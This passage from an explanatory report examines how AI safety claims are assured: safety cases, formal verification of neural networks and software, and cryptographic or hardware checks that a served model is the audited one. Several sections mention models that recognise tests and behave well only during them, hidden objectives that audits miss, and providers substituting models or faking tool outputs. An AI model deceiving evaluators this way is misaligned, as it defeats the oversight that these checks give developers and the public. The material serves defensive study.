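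The assumption about 30 years of flying resembles Anthropic's argument from earlier models. In both cases a good record is real evidence of safety, but it is little evidence against a rare combination of events that hasn't happened yet. A new model also differs from its predecessor, whereas the Nimrod's record came from the same type of aircraft. Anthropic was more careful here than the Nimrod team, because it warned that the argument worked only for a model similar to one it had already deployed and could not show that all its future models would be safe.

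METR also did much more than QinetiQ. It read the whole case for Opus 4.6, asked more than two dozen questions and published its objections. But it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and would have struggled to catch a developer determined to deceive it.

### Leveson's criticism and the proposed remedies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases in general risk the same problems as the Nimrod's. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she points to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to collect favourable evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson thinks safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She found little good evidence that safety cases prevent more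 accidents than other forms of regulation.

Defenders reply that a good safety case already requires a thorough search for hazards, and that the Nimrod case was done badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to discourage authors from assuming from the start that the system is safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, since an outside contractor may know less about how people use the equipment.

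Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to build disagreement into the argument with their method, Assurance 2.0. It requires authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might be wrong, and either answer each one or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. For Opus 4.6, an obvious defeater would be that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. METR's reviews already do something similar by listing each objection with its severity and noting which ones Anthropic has resolved.

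An open doubt has to be recorded, but it also has to have consequences, such as a delay to the release or a restriction on how people can use the system. The Nimrod's safety case listed many hazards that were still open, but the project went ahead as if somebody had dealt with them.

The other main remedy is independent challenge: at least one competent reader should have the job of refuting the case, with enough access and time to do it. Anthropic has an internal team that reviews its risk reports, but its members work for the company whose case they are challenging. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. SecureBio later began reviewing one chapter of that report. Apollo's work at OpenAI is closer to independent challenge, because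 its job is to test four specific claims, but this depends on Apollo getting the access it needs.

Unlike an offshore regulator, neither METR nor Apollo can stop a system from operating until its safety case is good enough. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR began its review, and Anthropic kept the right to veto the review's publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

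## Formal proof: from aircraft collision networks to software around AI

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, which can cover only a tiny share of the inputs a system might receive. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called its specification, on every allowed input. Engineers have produced such proofs for small neural networks and for some ordinary software. They have nothing comparable for the claims people most want to check about large language models, such as that a model will never help anyone make a weapon.

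### A proof worked by hand

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and calculates:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many networks apply it at every unit. The specification here is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Trying a million pairs of inputs wouldn't prove this, because untested pairs might behave differently. A simple alternative is to track the range of each quantity. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − y) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(y − x). The output is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It allows for both terms being 1 at once, which is impossible because the first is positive only when x is larger than y, and the second only when y is larger than x.

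Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least as large as y, the second term is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first term is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification holds. A specification of "at most 0.9" would be false, with x = 1 and y = 0 as a counterexample.

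Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, so each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten ReLUs have up to 1,024 cases, and 300 have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

Verification programs therefore try to avoid splitting. One way is to bound each ReLU from above with a straight line. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives an upper bound of (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2, in which x and y cancel to leave 1. Because the lines preserve how each term depends on x and y, they prove the tighter bound without splitting. In larger networks the lines are often too loose on their own, so the leading programs combine them with splitting.

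### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early proofs were about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had found that 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 MB in total, could replace a 2 GB table of instructions. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

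*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a program that could prove properties of these networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the specification. It first lets some ReLUs take impossible values, then repairs them, and it splits a ReLU into two cases only if several repairs fail to settle it. If it rules out every such input, the specification holds.

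| Specification | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring instruction | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the instruction is never "clear of conflict" (the slower of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
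| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the instruction is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the instruction is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was a weak left turn, the next is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The proofs of the first specification took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. But Katz and colleagues showed that even simple questions about such networks are NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

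Of the two false specifications, the last one in the table exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original lookup table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining. The other failed in 35 networks, but the failure was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous instruction, so the specification was wrong and the networks could stay as they were.

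Even the successful proofs cover only the networks' instructions. Proving that aircraft following those instructions won't collide would also require a mathematical model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

### What verification programs can handle in 2026

Verification programs now compete every year on the same set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 programs and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 186 ACAS Xu problems have a combined limit of six hours, or just under two minutes each. In 2017, Reluplex proved the first specification in the table above for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network, though computers have also become faster since then.

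The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The organisers set 18 problems about it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, are harder to analyse. Two vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model in which researchers planted the AuditBench behaviours, is about a million times larger. The competition's sentence classifier has 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input.

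The specifications also differ from what people want to know about chatbots. A typical one for an image classifier is that its answer stays the same if no pixel in a particular picture changes by more than a small amount. This covers infinitely many pictures, but they all look almost identical. A comparable proof for a chatbot might show that small changes to the numbers that encode one question don't change the answer. It wouldn't cover the same question in different words, and nobody has a formula that picks out every request for help with a weapon.

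Verification programs can also be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two programs disagree, the one that reports that a specification is false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can test by running the network. They have no such simple test for an answer that a specification holds. One entry, SobolBox, bases such answers on samples, so its author calls them "high-confidence but unsound". Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

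AI is already making these programs easier to write. Two researchers using Claude Code took two months to build Vibecheck, which came second.

### How understanding shortens a proof

A proof can be much shorter if its author knows how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. The most direct way to prove accuracy is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, that takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four and more than 10^18 for lists of ten.

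Now suppose interpretability research shows that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output. Without running the network on every list, a proof can bound how much more weight a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how much the smaller ones can disturb the copying. These bounds guarantee a minimum accuracy. The researchers wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes the proofs shorter.

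They also found that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. This is a stricter check than asking whether investigators find the explanation useful, because one that only sounds plausible should produce a loose bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites later work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

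The main obstacle is what the 2024 paper calls "compounding structureless errors". Even a good explanation of a network leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way. For example, 100 errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1, although with random signs they would typically add up to only about 0.1. The paper suggests settling for estimates of the typical case. These could work for much larger networks, but they would lose the protection against rare or deliberately chosen inputs that makes a proof attractive.

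### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about the numbers it outputs. Their approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
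- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a set of driving rules.

Their argument starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers may be less skilled than later attackers, and a model that recognises tests can behave well during them and badly afterwards. A proof covers even the inputs that nobody thought to try. Bridge builders similarly moved from trial and error to theory. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade.

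The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. A verifier could check each plan or piece of code the system produces and reject any that it couldn't prove safe. If the world model and specification were right, a hidden objective would do little damage, since the verifier would stop harmful plans whatever their motive. An untrusted AI could even write the proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Regulators would also get a number they could limit, such as the yearly probability of a serious accident.

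Dalrymple and colleagues think some uses of formal proof are feasible, including DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine would reduce the danger from a chatbot's bad advice without anyone having to prove anything about the chatbot.

### Harm, the physical world and the replies

One of the main objections Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is that nobody knows how to specify harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Developers could instead require that a model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also forbid something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. A capable system trying to comply may then find ways to do so while still causing harm, an example of Goodhart's law.

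In reply, they suggest using several specifications together, or cautious ones that forbid more than necessary. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. An engineer can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This works well for cars but less well for chatbots, whose worst effects come later and depend on what people do with the answers. A cautious specification that ruled out all chemistry advice would be easy to write, but it would make the chatbot useless to chemists.

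The other objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can account for errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. At 0.001% per step, it is 99%. So the world model has to be extremely accurate, and somebody has to check its accuracy against reality, which brings back many of the problems of testing.

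They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because people might not be able to read the system's model. An attacker also needs only one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier approves.

The paper's best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. Reviewers can then dispute each assumption, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. But a written assumption can still be false or impossible to check. One of the paper's examples is an AI system for medical diagnosis, whose world model would include "a model of the human body".

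### The change of plan at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has paid for research along these lines since 2024. Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, now runs it. The original plan included building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers", systems that let through only actions with a verified guarantee.

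By May 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

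These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. ARIA still hopes to reach energy grids and medical devices, but for now it is concentrating on software, where the specification and the surrounding world are much easier to describe.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

For ordinary software, the world model can be as small as a description of a processor and an operating system. seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), is the standard example of how much work such proofs used to take. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

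In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the start-up Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to some part of a library. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and proved 239 of them.

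EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains what each proof covers. For one test program and every input smaller than 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have built into the code). The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The program is the version compiled for RISC-V processors. It runs as a single thread and contains all the library code it needs.
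- The mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux match the real ones in every respect that matters.
- Rocq, the software that checked the proof, made no mistake.
- The user is running the same code as in the proof. Claude repaired some bugs before completing its proofs, so older copies of those libraries don't have the guarantee.

The proof doesn't cover parts of the library that the test never calls, or the same library compiled for an Intel laptop. It also doesn't show that the program gives the right answers. A decompression program that turned every file into zeros could pass if it didn't crash.

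The comparison with seL4 therefore exaggerates how much cheaper proof has become. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. Still, covering every input up to 64 MB is a great improvement on fuzzing. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug Claude found in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests could easily miss it for years.

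Nobody could read all 180 million lines of proof, so people rely on a checker that is small enough to examine closely. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Programmers have written the core of Lean, a similar system, in several languages so that the versions can check one another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Not having to trust the model is a large advantage over other uses of AI in assurance. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to worry about whether GPT-5.6 Sol was analysing the evidence honestly, whereas people can rely on a dishonest model's proof if it passes the checker and they have understood the specification.

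Such proofs could support some claims about AI services. For example, a developer might prove that its software sends every answer through a safety filter before the user sees it. But the filter is usually a neural network, and proving that it recognises every dangerous answer would raise all the problems of specifying what counts as harm.

### Cheaper proofs and difficult specifications

AI has reduced the labor of proof most clearly where people had already specified what to prove. The fuzz tests supplied most of the specification for the 123 libraries, and almost everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash. In February 2026, Theorem, which sells this kind of work, reported that AI had translated and verified all 1,276 statements in a textbook with about two person-days of human work, compared with its own estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. The statements to prove were already in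 the textbook.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested bug-finding without a specification. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each involving a program that broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Code review and informal proofs not checked by software were the most successful of the four methods it used.

| Method | Bugs found when given the rule | Bugs found when inferring the rule |
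|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Code review | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

Later Claude models had memorized many of the older bugs in training, but this can't easily explain the gap, since memorization could help in both conditions. A more serious problem is that the researchers supplied rules they knew the code had broken, which showed the model where to look. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of the difficulty comes from working out the rule.

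People who verify software for a living report the same change. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer, a verification company, sells help with all three, but their example is a good one. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a toolkit for building AI agents in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is correct. If the model's description is inaccurate, a valid proof about the description may not apply to the code.

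Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now runs a start-up that aims to verify software with AI. Metz reports on this work in *Cyber Defence* and notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

AI is also getting better at inferring specifications. When models had to infer the rules in Anthropic's test, code review found 5 of the 21 bugs with Claude Opus 4.5, 11 with Mythos 5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2. For some narrow dangers, ordinary software can write the specification. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a tool that lists the conditions under which each risky operation in a program is safe and requires a language model to prove them. In a trial, it produced code that provably couldn't be made to open files outside its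 permitted folder.

The evidence supports the view that AI has made it easier to prove things about software, but has done less to make it easier to specify what to prove. Specification is also getting easier for ordinary software, because a model can often infer what a program should do from its code, its documentation and the way people use it. There is no similar record of which chatbot answers are harmful, and people who agree that a program shouldn't crash may still disagree about which answers are harmful.

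## Proving that the model in service is the model that was checked

An audit, a test result or a formal proof applies only to the version of a model that somebody examined. Customers and many assessors use a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, and the text doesn't show which model produced it. A company can therefore publish a good report on one model and serve another under the same name, deliberately or by mistake.

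### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which is better. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison in *Llama 4*, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

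The Maverick that people could download was a different model from the one Meta had entered on LMArena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customised model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then ranked the released version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

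Meta had partly disclosed the difference by calling the entry experimental in its announcement. The votes were real evidence about the model people had voted on, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank would have downloaded a different one. LMArena could correct the ranking because the released model's weights were public. With a closed model, it would have had to rely on whatever the company's API served.

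### Comparing services with the reference weights

Many companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. Some save money by quantizing the weights (storing each number less precisely), which can change the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way for customers to detect such changes.

One answer can't settle the matter, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Gao and colleagues therefore compared two sets of answers. In their main test they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each from Meta's published weights and ten from the service. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same character, and then calculated:

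distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two continuations from the same source match at 60 positions on average, while continuations from different sources match at 55. The distance is 60 + 60 − (2 × 55) = 10. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to 0. The researchers repeatedly compared two sets of continuations, both from the reference weights, to see how large a distance chance alone could produce. They then chose a threshold that a service running the reference model would have at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

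In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven of the services differed from Meta's weights. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 31 faithful services would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance can't explain 11. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of those two, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says Together AI did not see the work before publication.

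A failed test doesn't show why a service differs. The company might have quantized the model, added a watermark, made a mistake in its settings or used another model. A pass doesn't prove that the models are the same. In trials on models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked themselves, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts.

### Resellers and partial substitution

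The problem is worse among unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 models from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A safety study that used one of these resellers could therefore have reached conclusions about the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove that substitution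 occurred.

A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a finding that equality tests fail when the provider substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give under any ordinary settings. It reports that when rival methods were adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, they could not detect 10% substitution using 200 requests.

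A much sharper test is possible if the provider also shares the random seed it used to pick words. With the seed and the same weights, a checker can predict almost exactly which words should appear. The match won't be perfect, because hardware and software effects can change the output even when the model and seed are the same, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains. *DiFR* (2025) allows for these small differences and can still distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

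All these methods need a trusted copy of the model or trusted samples of its answers. Outsiders have neither for a closed model, unless they trust the developer's API to supply the samples. They can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, but that shows only whether the service has changed. A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's account and send only that account's requests to the model that was checked, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their pollution controls fully only in laboratory tests.

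### Hashes, secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. If the file contains a model's weights, changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work out the weights from the hash. A developer that publishes the hash therefore commits itself to exact weights without revealing them. An auditor can put the same hash in its report so that nobody can later dispute which model it tested. However, the developer could still run a different model from the one whose hash it published.

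A secure chip can close that gap. It contains a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware records a hash of it and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, partly by encrypting the connections between chips. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the chip signs a hash of the weights and later a statement that ties them to a particular system prompt, input and output. Each signed statement includes a new number, so a provider can't reuse an old statement.

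A zero-knowledge proof does the same job with mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer records the intermediate numbers in the model's calculation and expresses the rules connecting them as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false equation. If the degree is one million and there are 10^37 possible points, a false equation has at most a 10^−31 chance of passing. Random masking prevents the values the checker sees from revealing the weights. Unlike formal verification, each proof covers only one calculation on one input.

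### Following one claim

Suppose a developer claims that the model answering its customers gave toxic replies in 2.4% of an auditor's tests. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to check such a claim with secure chips:

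1. Commit. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions, and the developer settles on the weights. Hashes identify all of them.
2. Audit. The developer and the auditor each confirm that a secure environment is running the published software, and then send it their files in encrypted form. It runs the tests, and the chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
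3. Serve. The developer loads the model into a secure environment that deals with customers. The software there hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the log.
4. Attest. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.
5. Check. The customer's software verifies the signature and looks up the audit in the log.

A customer who gets a harmful answer can also show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

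Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for the unquantized model on an ordinary GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the secure environment roughly doubled the price. GPUs with built-in protection are far more practical. Song cites tests in which the protection reduced an NVIDIA H100's throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a processor and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds.

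One option in the protocol weakens the link between audit and service. A developer may have a quantized copy audited and serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. The statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantized model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though some of their other settings also differed.

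### Audits with zero-knowledge proofs

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

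Researchers tested such audits on a small recommender system and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed to run on phones. One audit, which cost $10.59, estimated a film's rank among a recommender's suggestions to check whether the system was suppressing it. Another, which compared a copyright holder's picture with 1,020 training images, cost $108. The most expensive, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions. Checking each training proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision.

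ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect poisoned training data, meaning data altered to corrupt the model. If a developer starts from a public pre-trained model, the copyright audit doesn't cover the images used to train that model.

Proofs of training now exist for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, for which proving the training calculations on 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, so proving a whole training run this way is still far from practical.

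### Proofs about large language models

Proofs that a language model produced a particular output have improved quickly. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, and found that it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second, about 1,560 times as long. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a much lower ratio of proving time to generation time for a far larger model. Solberg and Song both describe FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in 2026.

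| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the prompt on a fast commercial system | About 19 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion) | About 103 times as long as running the model | 8 MiB | Designed to, but not fully proved for this version |

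The ratios aren't directly comparable, because each compares proving with a different way of running a model. The systems also differ in coverage, since Sable proves a whole reply while FlashProve by default checks only one token. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable suits only open-weight models because about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal them.

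Sable and FlashProve both need an exact definition of the calculation, but rounding in the model's usual arithmetic can vary between machines, so they use whole numbers instead. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An auditor should test the whole-number version, because the proofs are about that version.

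Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the ordinary arithmetic unchanged and checks a random sample of the calculation, allowing for normal rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every answer and still pass. Song chose this 50% limit because the usual ways of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the calculation. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

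Customers can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers instead of every answer. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, a random sample of 44 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one from that model. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Proving just 1% of answers at about 100 times the normal cost would still roughly double the provider's computing bill. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output.

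### What still has to be taken on trust

These methods can establish which weights a provider used and whether it ran the stated calculation, but not whether the model is safe. If auditors missed a hidden objective, the model in service still has it, and a signed statement will correctly confirm that this is the audited model. A signed test score also has all the weaknesses of the test.

Proving that an answer came from committed weights isn't enough unless somebody has examined those weights. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros or have a simple structure, so the model nominally has the advertised size but needs much less computation. An audit tied to the same hash would make the attack harder, because the hollow model would have to pass it.

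With secure chips, everyone also has to trust the manufacturer. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon supplied both the security technology and the computers. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that people can choose which maker's signature to trust. However, a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the weights or the test questions.

Attackers have also broken chips that worked as designed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets through a device placed between a computer and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD processors. Someone with a chip's signing key could forge statements about what the chip had run. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's technology is not meant to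 prevent physical attacks, and that users have to trust whoever houses the machine.

*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. That helps against intruders, but much less against the company being checked if it owns the data centre. Inspectors enforcing a treaty might therefore have to control access to the machines as well as check the signatures.

A hash of the weights does not cover the software around the model. It stays the same when a developer rewrites the system prompt, removes a filter or gives the model access to e-mail, and any of these changes could make the service more dangerous. The developer can also commit to the prompt and filters, and FlashProve-Next can prove that the developer used a committed prompt without revealing its text. The developer would then need a new commitment, and perhaps a new audit, each time it changed the prompt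 or filters.

Tool results are harder to verify because they come from outside the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could invent a tool's output to steer what an AI agent does next, and that existing proofs cover only the model's calculation. Song's system can show which tool results the model received, but not whether they were true. If an agent made a payment because it read a false bank balance, every signature and proof about the model could still be valid.
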